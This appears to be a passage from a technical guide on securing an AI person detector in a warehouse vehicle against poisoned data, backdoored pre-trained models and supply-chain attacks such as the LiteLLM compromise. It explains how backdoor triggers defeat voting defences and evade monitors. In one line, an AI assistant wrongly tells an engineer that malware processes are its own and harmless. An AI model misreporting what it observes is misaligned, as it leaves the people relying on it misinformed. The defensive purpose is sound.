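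Wang and Feizi made each model smaller, so training all 16 took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for the single model. However, classifying the same pictures took about eight times as long. If the vehicle's detector took 400 milliseconds per picture instead of 50, the vehicle would travel another 0.7 metres at 2 metres per second before it reacted.

The vote can also help when an attacker inserts more pictures than it is guaranteed to withstand, because one bad picture is often too few to corrupt a model. With sixteen models, the guarantee covers at most eight inserted pictures. When Wang and Feizi inserted 32, using an obvious black square as the trigger, the attack succeeded 22.5 per cent of the time, compared with 70.3 per cent against a single model. It succeeded 57 per cent of the time with 64 poisoned pictures, or about four per model, and 84 per cent with about eight per model. If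 an attacker planted 300 images in the vehicle's training set, each of 50 models would get about six. The vehicle's models and pictures are different from those in the experiment, but the results at four and eight pictures per model are not reassuring.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee somewhat by reusing each image in several models. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) calculates limits on how much poisoned data can affect the training itself, and could perhaps be combined with voting. However, *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, voting across separate groups is already close to the best possible defence when the models learn efficiently from little data. Better ways of learning from 400 images would then help more than better voting schemes.

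### Why a shared pre-trained model defeats the vote

Starting all 50 models from the same public pre-trained detector is the obvious way to train on 400 images, but the guarantee then no longer covers that detector, which is the component the maker has most reason to worry about.

Levine and Feizi's proof treats the training procedure, including the pre-trained weights, as fixed and covers only changes to the images that go into it. If the weights contain the zigzag backdoor and fine-tuning does not remove it, all 50 models will vote "no person" when the jacket appears. With ties going to "person", the formula then gives its largest possible result, certifying that inserting 24 warehouse images could not change the answer. This is true even though the answer is wrong, because the proof guarantees only that the vote is stable.

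Levine and Feizi's second method has a similar limit. It learns one shared set of features from all the pictures without their labels, then trains each model with the labels from its own group. This greatly reduces the loss of accuracy. With 400 groups of traffic signs, the vote was 95.8 per cent accurate, and the result for half the test signs withstood 176 changed labels. But the guarantee covers only changed labels, because an altered picture could affect the shared features and therefore every model's vote.

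That version would work against the labelling contractor, who can change labels but not pictures, if the maker trained the shared features itself on pictures it trusted. It would not protect against the publisher of the pre-trained model. The image seller could also plant far more than 25 images, the most that 50 models can guarantee protection against. For this vehicle, running two or three detectors from unrelated publishers would probably be a better use of the onboard computer than running 50 copies of one.

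### Letting the detector slow the vehicle but never speed it up

Voting between AI models is the last resort in the functional safety approach too. Egawa and Mariani (2022), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, presented the designs in the draft of ISO/IEC TR 5469. One is a non-AI back-up that takes over when a monitor detects an unsafe condition. Another is a supervisor that keeps the AI's actions within safe limits. Engineers turn to voting between redundant AI models when neither a back-up nor safe limits are available, but the warehouse vehicle can have both.

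The maker can write the supervisor as a short conventional program that sets the highest permitted speed. The detector can request a lower speed but not a higher one. A backdoored detector can fail to slow the vehicle, or slow it for no reason, but it can't make the vehicle exceed the limit.

The limit depends on how far away the scanner can detect a person and how quickly the vehicle stops. Suppose the scanner reliably detects a person in dark clothing at 2.5 metres, the brakes start to act 0.3 seconds later, and a loaded vehicle then slows by 1.5 metres per second each second.

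| Speed | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.3 m | 0.3 m | 0.6 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.6 m | 1.3 m | 1.9 m |
| 3 m/s | 0.9 m | 3.0 m | 3.9 m |

At 2 metres per second, the vehicle stops more than half a metre short of a stationary person, but at 3 metres per second it would hit them at about 2 metres per second. A 3-metre-per-second limit therefore does not protect the wearer of the jacket if the detector contains a backdoor.

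People also walk, and someone approaching at 1.5 metres per second would cover nearly 2.5 metres while the vehicle stopped from 2 metres per second, so the scanner would react too late. From 1 metre per second, the vehicle and the walker together cover about 2.1 metres, which is within the scanner's range. The maker could allow 2 metres per second only in aisles closed to pedestrians, where a worker might still be standing at a shelf, and 1 metre per second elsewhere. Warehouse managers will object that trips through the shared areas take three times as long as at full speed. A scanner with a longer reliable range would be a better way to shorten those trips than a higher speed limit that relies on the detector.

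### Checking the pictures and watching the detector

A monitor is a program that checks the system while it runs. The simplest monitors check the camera. They can confirm that the picture changes while the wheels turn, that it is neither too dark nor blurred, and that a mark painted on the vehicle's frame appears where it should. These checks catch a dirty lens or a faulty camera driver, but they don't catch a zigzag jacket, because the image of it is normal.

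Some monitors look for the trigger itself. STRIP, one of several that ETSI describes, makes many altered copies of each incoming picture, usually by blending it with others. The model's answers normally vary from copy to copy, but a strong trigger keeps forcing the same answer, so unusually uniform answers suggest a trigger. ETSI notes that triggers don't always behave like this, and that most such methods must run the model many times for each input. These methods also suit classifiers better than this detector. If a backdoor hides only the wearer of the jacket, the detector would probably still find the people in the blended pictures, so its answers would vary as usual.

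Another approach is to find the part of the image that most influences the model's answer and replace it with generated content. ETSI's example requires access to the training data, which the publisher of the pre-trained model never released. The replacement could also erase a real person from the image, so the approach is unsuitable for this vehicle.

The scanner offers a better check because the attacker's pattern does not affect what it measures. Whenever the scanner stops the vehicle for an obstacle, the onboard computer can save the camera picture and the detector's output, and a person can review the cases in which the detector reported nobody. Suppose a warehouse has 500 encounters a day between vehicles and people, and the detector missed about one person in 1,000 during testing. The reviewer should then find about one missed person every two days. Five or more in one day would happen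 by chance about once in 16 years, so the maker should treat this as a sign that the detector is faulty or that someone has found its trigger.

This monitor finds misses only after the scanner has processed them, and an attacker who uses the trigger once will not stand out. The expected rate must also come from data the attacker could not change. NCSC-NZ makes the same point about any reference data used to judge a model's behaviour.

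### Falling back to a safe state

A monitor is useful only if the vehicle responds safely to its alarms. Most warehouse vehicles can simply stop, since a stationary vehicle rarely hurts anyone, although one that stops across a fire exit or with a raised load can still be a hazard. The maker could set the responses as follows.

| What the monitor finds | What the vehicle does |
|---|---|
| The detector has sent no result for 0.2 seconds | Slows to 1 m/s everywhere |
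| The camera picture is frozen, dark or blurred | Slows to 1 m/s everywhere |
| The scanner reports a fault or stops responding | Stops, and restarts only when a maintainer has checked it |
| Reviewers find too many missed people | All vehicles with the same weights slow to 1 m/s until the maker has investigated or restored an earlier version |

The monitor should run on its own small controller. If it ran on the onboard computer, a malicious library could stop the detector and keep sending the monitor reassuring results. The brakes should also engage when signals stop arriving, so that a cut cable has the same effect as an alarm.

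An attacker can also abuse the fallback. Someone who learns that the vehicle slows down when the picture is dark could tape over the lenses and slow the whole warehouse, though that is still much better than an injury. Staff might disable the monitor, as they might a detector with too many false alarms. To discourage this, the maker should make the cause of a slowdown easy to see, for example with a message that says "clean camera".

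### Two protections that fail together

The vehicle now has a detector and a scanner. Suppose, for simplicity, that each misses 1 person in 1,000, and that someone gets hurt only if both miss that person. If the misses were independent, both would miss 1 person in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000).

The camera and the scanner are unlikely to fail fully independently. A worker in a dark coat in an unlit loading bay is hard for the camera to see, and dark cloth also reflects less of the scanner's light. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and the share of one channel's failures that also affect the other is often called the beta factor. If each channel misses 1 person in 1,000 and the beta factor is 5 per cent, both channels miss 0.05 × 1/1,000 of all people for the shared reason, or 1 in 20,000. The remaining misses coincide by chance for about 1 person in a million, which hardly changes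 the total.

| Share of misses with a common cause | People missed by both channels |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | About 1 in 91,000 |
| 5% | About 1 in 20,000 |
| 20% | About 1 in 5,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

If 5 per cent of misses have a common cause, the pair is about 50 times worse than it would be if the channels' misses were independent. Reducing either channel's other misses then achieves very little. The maker gets more from lighting the loading bay or issuing reflective vests.

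A shared supplier can raise the common share of misses above 5 per cent. Suppose the maker saved money by replacing the scanner with a second camera detector, fine-tuned from the same public model, and that 1 person in 10,000 wears something that sets off the model's backdoor. Both detectors miss all of those people. Together they miss 1 person in 20,000 for ordinary shared reasons and another 1 in 10,000 because of the backdoor, about 1 in 6,700 in total. The common share rises from 5 to nearly 14 per cent, but tests without the trigger would still show 5 per cent.

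Even the 14 per cent depends on how often the trigger appears, which the attacker decides. For tampering, the engineers should therefore ask which single supplier or intruder could make both channels fail, instead of using the beta factor.

Egawa and Mariani list ways to make redundant AI components differ, including separate development teams, labelling rules, training data, hardware and sensors. Each removes some shared causes of failure and leaves others.

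| Second channel | What it still shares with the detector | Who could defeat both |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the detector on a second camera | The weights, images, labels and software | The model's publisher, the image seller, the labelling contractor or the framework's maintainers |
| Another publisher's detector, fine-tuned on the same purchased images | The images, labels and software | The image seller, the labelling contractor or the framework's maintainers |
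| The laser scanner | The maintenance tool | The tool's vendor, or an intruder with access to it |

The scanner is the best choice, and its remaining weakness is the maintenance tool. The maker could require a physical key on the scanner to change its stopping distance, and not give a copy to the maintainer who loads the detector's weights. An intruder in the maintenance network could still replace the detector, but the vehicle would stop at the same distance as before.

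## Updating components and responding to a compromise

The vehicle's maker tested and approved one specific set of files. Vendors and volunteers will keep releasing new versions of those files for the twelve years the vehicle may stay in service. Some releases will fix dangerous flaws and a few may introduce them, so the maker needs a way to decide how quickly to install each one.

### The conflict between patching and revalidation

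A security team wants to install a fix before attackers exploit the flaw, while safety engineers want to know what else the fix changes. A library update that slows the detector, for example, leaves the vehicle less room to stop. The IET calls for an impact assessment of any change with safety implications, including side effects on other systems and operators, followed by new testing, verification and validation.

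The IET advises applying security patches regularly and in line with the policy on re-assuring the system after a change, but it doesn't say which takes priority when a flaw is urgent and the tests take three weeks. ETSI requires operators to deliver security updates to end-users. It also recommends that developers treat a major update as a new model and repeat the security tests, but it doesn't define "major".

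Two incidents involving LiteLLM, an open-source program that passes requests to AI models from many companies, show the risks of updating too quickly and too slowly. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions, and computers that installed the newest release automatically ran them. In April, the maintainers disclosed an accidental flaw that let outsiders read the database behind LiteLLM's proxy server. ThaiCERT's *SQL Injection Vulnerability Found in LiteLLM* (2026) reports attempts to exploit the flaw within about 36 hours of it appearing in a public advisory database. The entry in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, shows that CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 8 May and set an 11 May deadline for action.

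Dholakia and Jaffer report in *Security Update* that the April flaw affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. After the March attack, the maintainers had named 1.82.6 as a safe version to stay on. A company that ran the proxy server, moved to 1.82.6 and then stopped updating was therefore safe from the malware but exposed to the flaw.

### Ways to reduce the conflict

Pinning means fixing each component at an exact version, so that a build never picks up a new release automatically. The *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the public registry that distributes most Python software, says the pinned list must include hashes as well as version numbers. The vehicle maker's internal store already works this way. Pinning also keeps out fixes, so somebody has to watch for newly reported flaws in the pinned versions.

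A waiting period delays the installation of every new release, typically by three days, so that others have time to find malware in it. PyPI recommends this, with an exception for security fixes. Two popular update tools make that exception by default. The method depends on other people installing the release first and noticing a problem.

In a staged release, the maker updates a test vehicle, then one warehouse, then the rest. This catches crashes and slow responses but usually misses rare faults. If a fault appears once in 1,000 vehicle-days, running five vehicles for a week has about a 3 per cent chance of revealing it. Meanwhile, the vehicles still waiting for the update keep the flaw it is meant to fix.

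Temporary restrictions allow time for the analysis. Safety's *LiteLLM has SQL Injection in Proxy API key verification* (2026) lists one for the April flaw. Users who could not upgrade immediately could close the attacker's route to the database by changing a logging setting. The vehicle manufacturer could disconnect vehicles from the maintenance network or lower their speed limit. Customers will perhaps accept such restrictions for a week, but not for a year.

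Much of the delay comes from deciding what to test, and the maker can settle that before any flaw appears. Its safety engineer and any outside assessor agree on a change plan that defines which changes may be released after which checks.

| Change | Checks agreed in advance | Target time |
|---|---|---|
| Lower speed limit | The safety engineer approves it alone, because it can only slow the vehicle | 1 hour |
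| Security fix in a library | Arrival checks, then the old and new software must give the same detections on 5,000 stored pictures, within the same time limit | 2 days |
| Fine-tuning on new images from an approved source | All tests for poisoned data and private test images | 3 weeks |
| New pre-trained model, camera or scanner setting | Outside the plan, so a new hazard analysis comes first | No fixed time |

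The comparison on stored pictures works because a security fix should not change the detector's output. If every detection is the same, the earlier accuracy tests still apply and the engineers need not repeat them. The comparison would not expose a malicious library that worked normally while it ran, so the plan keeps the arrival checks.

### When a hosted model changes without notice

A supplier can replace a hosted model, which runs on the supplier's servers, at any time, so the maker keeps such models out of the vehicle's safety functions. The maker might still use one to suggest labels for training images. Suppose the supplier changes that model, and the new one draws no box around people half hidden by shelves. The labellers accept most suggestions without much thought, so the next detector learns to miss such people too.

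ETSI recommends, but does not require, that developers offer versioned interfaces, which let a customer keep receiving a named version. Suppliers eventually retire old versions. The maker can check for changes by sending the service the same 200 pictures every morning and comparing the answers with stored ones. If a new model treats one picture in 100 differently, the 200 have an 87 per cent chance of including at least one such picture. If it treats one in 1,000 differently, the chance is only 18 per cent.

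When the answers change, the maker usually can't restore the old model because it never had a copy. It can stop accepting the model's suggestions and, if each label is dated, recheck every label made since the last morning the answers matched.

### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

The attack began in Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's maintainers used to check their own software. Aqua Security (2026), which owns Trivy, has described the early stages, and FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) gives a minute-by-minute account by the engineer who discovered the malware.

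| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late February | Attackers steal an access token from the Trivy project |
| 1 March | Trivy's team replaces its credentials but misses some |
| 19 March | The attackers use credentials that still work to publish malicious versions of Trivy |
| 24 March, 10:39 | They publish LiteLLM 1.82.7 on PyPI |
| 10:52 | They publish LiteLLM 1.82.8 |
| 10:58 | A plugin in the FutureSearch engineer's code editor installs 1.82.8 |
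| 11:09 | The engineer forces the laptop to restart after about 11,000 processes overwhelm it |
| 11:40 | The engineer finds the malware |
| 11:58 | A fresh download still contains it, and the engineer emails PyPI |
| 12:02 | FutureSearch publishes a warning |
| About 13:10 | PyPI quarantines the package |
| By 16:00 | PyPI and the maintainers have deleted both versions |

Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explain how the attackers probably got from the Trivy scanner to LiteLLM. LiteLLM's maintainers had not pinned Trivy to a fixed version, so their build system fetched a malicious one. All the build steps shared one environment, which also held the long-lived passwords for publishing releases. Trivy could therefore read those passwords, and the attackers used them to upload packages directly to PyPI.

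The malware collected passwords, access keys and cloud credentials and sent them to the attackers. The engineer noticed only because the malware had a bug. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) explains that the malicious file ran whenever Python started and then started Python again, so copies multiplied until the laptop stopped responding. The AI assistant that the engineer used to investigate first attributed the processes to its own software and concluded that they were not malware.

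The engineer's own project was pinned to an old, safe version of LiteLLM, but the malware came in through the editor plugin, which fetched its dependencies separately. Later that day, the engineer reopened the editor and set off the malicious package again.

Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46 minutes, ending at 11:25, which can't be right if the company's own engineer downloaded the malware at 11:58. PyPI gives 2 hours 32 minutes and puts the first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. Counted from 10:39, that is 11:58, when the engineer sent the email. PyPI's figure is therefore the most credible, and a company that checked its records only up to 11:25 would have missed more than half of the period.

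PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. Many came from automated builds, so this isn't a count of victims. Mercor, which supplies training data to large AI companies, confirmed a breach linked to the attack (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The vehicle's image seller could be breached in the same way, even if the vehicle contained no affected software.

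### Controls that would have limited the damage

Pinning dependencies to exact versions would have helped most. FutureSearch found that 88 per cent of the PyPI packages that depend directly on LiteLLM (2,054 of 2,337) allowed the malicious versions. LiteLLM's official container image, which pins its dependencies, was unaffected. Waiting three days before installing new releases would also have kept out both malicious versions, since PyPI removed them within hours.

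Restricting network access would have protected even a computer that installed the malware, because the malware had to send what it stole to an outside address. The vehicle maker's build servers can reach only the internal store, so the malware could not have sent out passwords stolen from them. The engineers' laptops need similar protection, because the FutureSearch infection began in an editor.

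LiteLLM's maintainers have since begun to separate security scanning from publishing, pin their build tools and replace stored passwords with short-lived credentials. FutureSearch argues that PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which ties uploads to a project's approved build process, would have prevented the attack. Trusted Publishers would have made the stolen PyPI password useless, but it doesn't protect the build process. Ultralytics, a widely used computer vision library, already used Trusted Publishers when attackers compromised it in December 2024. PyPI (2024) found that the first malicious versions were published through the project's own build process, because the attackers had tampered with a cache it used.

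### Responding to a compromise

ETSI requires developers and operators to create, test and maintain an incident management plan and a recovery plan. Operators must also adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI. ETSI only recommends ensuring that a known good state can be restored. For a safety-related system this should be compulsory, and the maker should demonstrate it by restoring such a state.

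1. Find out who is exposed. The data custodian searches the component records for the exact version and hash, including components that other components brought in.
2. Put the system in a safe state. If the search will take hours, this comes first.
3. Isolate affected computers. Staff disconnect them but don't erase them, since investigators will need the evidence.
4. Restore a known good state from a copy whose hash matches the approved one, and clear any local caches that could reinstall the bad version.
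5. Replace every credential that the affected computers could reach, working from a clean computer so that the malware can't steal the new ones.
6. Notify customers, suppliers and regulators. Who must hear, and how soon, depends on the country and on whether anyone was hurt, so a lawyer should prepare the list beforehand.
7. Re-approve the system with the usual two signatures before lifting any restriction.

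Teams tend to rush the fourth and fifth steps. Ultralytics released version 8.3.42 to fix its compromise, but ReversingLabs reports that this version contained the same malicious code because the maintainers hadn't found where the code was getting in. They released a clean version the same day. Two days later, attackers published two more malicious versions, probably with a password stolen in the original break-in. Trivy did not fully replace its credentials after a compromise, which had the same result on a larger scale.

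### Why a poisoned model needs a different recovery

An infected library usually has a clean earlier version that users can go back to. LiteLLM's maintainers could confirm that older releases were clean by comparing them with the public source code. A poisoned model, however, has no source code to compare it with. The fault may have entered during the original training, and every detector fine-tuned from that model may have inherited it.

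| What was compromised | Where a clean state can be found | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| A library | The last version before the attack | Reinstall that version and replace exposed credentials |
| The finished detector, swapped in storage | The approved file in the internal store | Reload it and find out who made the swap |
| The purchased images | The pre-trained model, before fine-tuning | Remove the bad images and fine-tune again |
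| The pre-trained model | Possibly no version the maker has ever used | Choose another pre-trained model and repeat the fine-tuning and testing |

In the last case, restoring last month's detector would bring back the same hidden behaviour. More fine-tuning on clean images may not remove it either.

The fault can also spread through the maker's own data. If engineers used the old detector to suggest labels, people wearing the attacker's trigger may have no box around them in the training set. A new, uncompromised model trained on this data would learn to ignore them. The custodian therefore needs to know which labels came from a model, and from which version.

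### A notice on Monday morning

At 07:30 on a Monday, the publisher of the vehicle's pre-trained model announces that an intruder had access to its training images for several months. The publisher lists the hashes of the affected models but can't say what the intruder changed. The maker has 160 vehicles in nine warehouses.

| Time | Owner | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Mon 07:40 | Data custodian | Finds a matching hash in the internal store, and sees from the inventory that every detector the maker has released came from that file |
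| 07:55 | Safety engineer | Limits all vehicles to 1 m/s everywhere, without waiting for proof |
| 08:15 | Maintainer | Confirms that 148 vehicles have accepted the limit, and phones the sites of the other 12, where operators take them out of use |
| 08:30 | Safety engineer | Rejects a proposal to restore last month's detector, which has the same origin |
| 09:00 | Data custodian | Blocks the model in the internal store and keeps one sealed copy for investigators |
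| 09:30 | Security tester | Confirms from the arrival records that the file could not run code, so nobody needs to replace passwords |
| 10:00 | Buyer | Writes to the nine customers, asks the publisher which images the intruder could reach, and has the lawyer check which authorities to tell |
| 11:00 | Safety engineer and model engineer | Choose one of the public models that the maker rejected earlier as the replacement |
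| Tue to Thu | Model engineer | Fine-tunes the replacement, leaving out labels that the old detector suggested |
| Next three weeks | Security tester | Repeats the full set of tests, including those on private images |
| Week 5 | Release approver and safety engineer | Sign the release for one warehouse, and for the rest a week later |

The decision at 07:55 can be quick because the engineers already know that the scanner alone can stop a vehicle travelling at 1 metre per second. The restriction doubles travel times in aisles where vehicles had been allowed 2 metres per second, so customers will press for an end date. The buyer should instead say when it will next update them, since nobody knows yet whether the replacement will pass.

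Switching off the suspect detector would be a mistake, because the detector can only slow the vehicle and still protects most workers if left on. This reasoning does not apply to an infected library, which could interfere with other programs on the onboard computer.

The maker originally rejected the replacement because it missed too many people at warehouse distances. If it fails again, the vehicles stay at 1 metre per second while the model engineer looks for another replacement. The letter to customers should already mention that possibility. ETSI requires operators to tell end-users about threats that developers can't resolve, and recommends describing the risk, the potential impact and what users should do.

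### What monitoring shows after release

Some changes come from the warehouse instead of the supply chain, such as when staff get new uniforms, a customer replaces the lighting, or a camera slowly loses focus. ETSI requires operators to log what the system and its users do, but only recommends analysing the logs for anomalies and gradual changes, so an operator could follow every requirement without ever looking at the logs.

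Slow changes are hard to detect in one warehouse. With 500 encounters a day and a normal miss rate of one person in 1,000, reviewers expect 3.5 misses a week. If they investigate whenever they count eight or more, a false alarm will occur about once in 37 weeks. But if the true miss rate doubles, the count will reach eight in only 40 per cent of weeks. Ten such warehouses combined would normally have 35 misses a week. A threshold of 50 would cause a false alarm about once in two years and would catch a doubling in more than 99 per cent of weeks. The maker should therefore ask customers for permission to combine their records before it needs them.

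Combining records can also hide a problem. If one warehouse's misses rise from 3.5 to 14 a week, the combined total rises only to about 46, below the alarm threshold, so reviewers have to check each warehouse's figure as well as the total.

Monitoring of this kind compares the detector's current behaviour with its past behaviour. It can't reveal a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet, and it may miss one that has been triggered only once. An attacker might also escape notice by changing the surroundings gradually. The IET warns that data drift may come from someone deliberately feeding the model biased data, so engineers should find the cause before they retrain the detector on recent pictures.

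Outside reports often reveal problems sooner than measurements do. The vehicle's maker learned from the publisher's notice about a fault that no log would have shown, and PyPI received 13 user reports about LiteLLM on the day of the attack. The person assigned to read security notices should therefore do so every working day, with a deputy covering holidays.

### Disposing of old models and vehicles

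After the new detector enters service, copies of the old one remain on vehicles, training servers and backups. ETSI requires organisations that retire a model or system to involve the data custodian and securely delete the relevant data and configuration details. The maker should delete the suspect weights everywhere except in the sealed copy, and keep their hash on the maintenance tool's blocklist. Otherwise, a maintainer might restore them from an old backup two years later.

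ETSI also requires secure disposal when an organisation transfers a model or training data to somebody else, so that security problems don't pass between systems. For example, if the maker sold its labelled images to another company, the buyer could receive labels that the suspect detector had suggested.

Retired vehicles can endanger those still in service. The IET gives the example of a retired system or its parts turning up on eBay, where an attacker can study them for weaknesses in similar systems. Before the maker or a customer sells or scraps a vehicle, a maintainer should erase the detector's weights, the logs and saved pictures, and the vehicle's keys to the maintenance network. The maker should then cancel those keys in case the erasure failed.

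## Judging whether the evidence is good enough

Before customers can use the vehicle, an assessor decides whether to accept it, accept it with conditions or refuse it. IEC 61508 requires a more independent assessor as the safety integrity level rises, from someone in the same company who did not build the vehicle to a separate organisation. The assessor has only the maker's file, a few days on site and the right to ask questions.

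### Claim, argument and evidence

In an assurance case, a claim is a statement that can be true or false. Evidence is a record or result that somebody else can check, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. A small piece of the vehicle's case might look like this:

- **Claim:** From 1 metre per second, a loaded vehicle stops before it reaches a stationary person.
- **Evidence:** Brake tests with a full load, and the range for dark clothing in the scanner's safety manual.
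- **Argument:** The vehicle needs 0.6 metres to stop, and the scanner detects the person at 2.5 metres.

The argument assumes that the floor is as dry as it was in the brake tests. Suppose a customer runs a cold store, where ice cuts the braking to a third. The vehicle then needs 1.3 metres to stop, so the claim still holds. But someone walking towards the vehicle at 1.5 metres per second would cover another 3.5 metres while it stopped, so the scanner would react too late. The maker should state the dry-floor assumption beside the claim, where that customer will see it.

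The IET organises an assurance case for AI around ten pillars, which include data, security, human factors and maintenance. It warns that resolving a conflict between pillars can weaken a pillar that engineers thought they had settled. For example, a security fix that slows the detector invalidates the test of how quickly the vehicle reacts.

### One branch of the vehicle's case

Suppose the maker claims that no single supplied component can cause the vehicle to strike a person. The assessor could expect these sub-claims.

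| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| A detector that misses everybody cannot cause a collision | The safety engineer replaces the detector with a program that always reports an empty aisle, then drives at standing and moving dummies in dark coats | Real people move less predictably than dummies |
| Software on the onboard computer cannot exceed the speed limit or block the scanner | The security tester makes the computer demand full speed without pause while a dummy stands ahead | Somebody may change the wiring later |
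| The maintenance tool cannot defeat both protections | The tester has full use of the tool but no scanner key, and tries to shorten the stopping distance and raise the speed limit | A technician may leave the key in the vehicle |
| Positioning software that reports the wrong aisle cannot cause a collision | The engineer feeds it a false position, so that the vehicle enters a shared aisle at 2 metres per second while a dummy walks towards it | The scanner reacts too late, so only the detector prevents a collision |
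| A faulty or altered scanner cannot cause a collision | The scanner's certificate, safety manual and firmware hash | Nothing else on the vehicle would stop it |

The test with the blind detector is probably the most valuable evidence in the file. Nobody can prove that the public model has no backdoor, but the engineer can show what happens when the detector misses everyone. The result covers both a poisoned image set and a dishonest publisher, since neither can make the detector miss more people than it did in the test.

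When the publisher announced a break-in, the safety engineer used the maintenance tool to lower every vehicle's speed limit remotely. If the same command can also raise the limit, an intruder could set it to 3 metres per second, and the vehicle would hit a standing worker at about 2 metres per second. The scanner's key would not prevent this, because the intruder would not need to touch the scanner. The maker should allow the remote command only to lower the limit, and require someone with a key at the vehicle to raise it. An assessor who read a description of the key without asking for the test could easily miss this weakness.

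The sub-claim about the scanner is false. The detector can only slow the vehicle, so if altered firmware made the scanner always report a clear aisle, the vehicle could push into somebody at low speed. The maker could add a bumper that cuts the power on contact, which would limit the injury but not prevent the collision. The maker could also exclude the scanner and the brakes from the main claim and make a separate case for each, using the manufacturers' certification and its own checks on the firmware. The assessor should prefer this narrower claim, because the customer can see from it which two parts the vehicle's safety depends on.

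### Evidence of process and evidence of behaviour

Process evidence shows that people followed the right steps. It includes supplier records, signed hashes, staff assessments and release signatures. Behaviour evidence shows what the component or vehicle did under known conditions, for example how often the detector missed a crouching worker.

Conventional safety engineering depends heavily on process evidence. The IET says engineers do not consider testing alone enough for a complex computer system, so the standards also require them to analyse each stage of the design. This works because engineers broadly agree on which methods prevent and control errors in conventional software. The IET finds no such consensus for the AI lifecycle. A signed training record shows which images the maker used, but it does not show that the detector finds people behind pallets. The same amount of process evidence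 therefore supports a brake controller much better than it supports the detector.

Here is a file that looks thorough and should fail.

| Contents | Pages | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bill of materials with a hash for every component | 96 | Process |
| Supplier questionnaires and contracts | 140 | Process |
| Staff assessments and access records | 61 | Process |
| Build records and release signatures | 48 | Process |
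| Information security certificate and audit report | 39 | Process |
| Detector test: 98.6 per cent accuracy on the image seller's own pictures | 2 | Behaviour |
| Brake test with no load | 4 | Behaviour |

Although every document may be genuine, 384 of the 390 pages give little evidence about whether the vehicle will hit somebody. The accuracy figure is a single overall score on pictures from the same seller as the training images, and the brake test leaves out the load that makes stopping hardest. The assessor should refuse the vehicle and ask for the blind-detector test, a loaded brake test, and miss rates by posture and distance on the maker's private images. These might add 20 pages and a week's work.

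A file that contains only evidence of how the model behaves is also not good enough. Without hashes and access records, the assessor cannot tell whether the tested weights are the ones in the vehicle, and tests on ordinary images will not reveal an attacker's hidden trigger.

The car industry's ISO/PAS 8800 asks for both kinds of evidence. According to Embedded Computing Design's *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026), a company must show that its engineers designed a system correctly and that the system behaves safely across a representative range of real conditions. The company must also define the conditions in which the AI may operate and show that the system enforces them while running. The warehouse vehicle enforces such a condition when it slows because the camera picture is dark.

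### Questions that expose a weak file

| Question | Good answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which file did you test? | A hash, which the maker compares with the one in a vehicle while the assessor watches | "The current version" |
| What happens if the detector reports nobody all day? | "The scanner stops the vehicle. Choose a dummy and we will repeat the test" | "The detector is 98.6 per cent accurate" |
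| What did testing make you change? | A dated list, including a speed limit that the engineers lowered | "Everything passed first time" |
| Who tried to prove you wrong? | A named tester who does not report to the project manager, with a list of findings | "Our developers test thoroughly" |
| What do you not know? | "What the original training images contained, which is why we rely on the scanner" | "There are no known issues" |
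| What would make you slow the fleet tomorrow? | "Five missed people in one warehouse in a day, or a warning from the publisher" | "We monitor performance" |
| Where should customers not use the vehicle? | "On icy floors, and on ramps, which we have not tested" | "It suits any warehouse" |

If every test passed first time, the tests were probably easy or the maker left out the failures. Makers can also rehearse good answers, so the assessor should pick one number from the file and ask to see the raw data behind it. A maker with real evidence usually needs only about an hour to find the pictures, the detector's output and the name of the person who ran the test.

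### What European law requires

A law binds the maker, while a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory. The strength of advice depends on its reasons. Harmonised standards fall between law and ordinary standards. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that a company that follows one is presumed to comply with the matching legal duties once the European Union has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal. Having "EN" in a standard's name does not create this presumption on its own.

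Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout their life. Providers must state accuracy figures in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, they must also take measures against attackers who manipulate training data or pre-trained components, the two main ways to attack the vehicle's detector. The article mentions back-up and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, and the scanner is an example. Article 15 sets no numerical thresholds, so an assessor will have to use standards to decide what is appropriate.

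The European Union postponed these duties in July 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in sensitive areas such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the delay was partly due to late harmonised standards, but that legislators chose fixed dates. Companies should not expect another extension if the standards are late again. A system on the market before its date falls under the Act only if its maker significantly changes the design afterwards.

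Article 15 will apply to the warehouse vehicle through machinery law. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that Article 15, like Articles 4 and 25, does not apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery, and EUROGIP concludes that a manufacturer will not, in principle, need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act. Unlike Articles 4 and 25, Article 15 is among the requirements that the Commission must write into machinery law by August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* notes that, until then, manufacturers may use harmonised standards adopted under the AI Act to support conformity with the Machinery Regulation, but as of July 2026 the standards committee had not yet published them.

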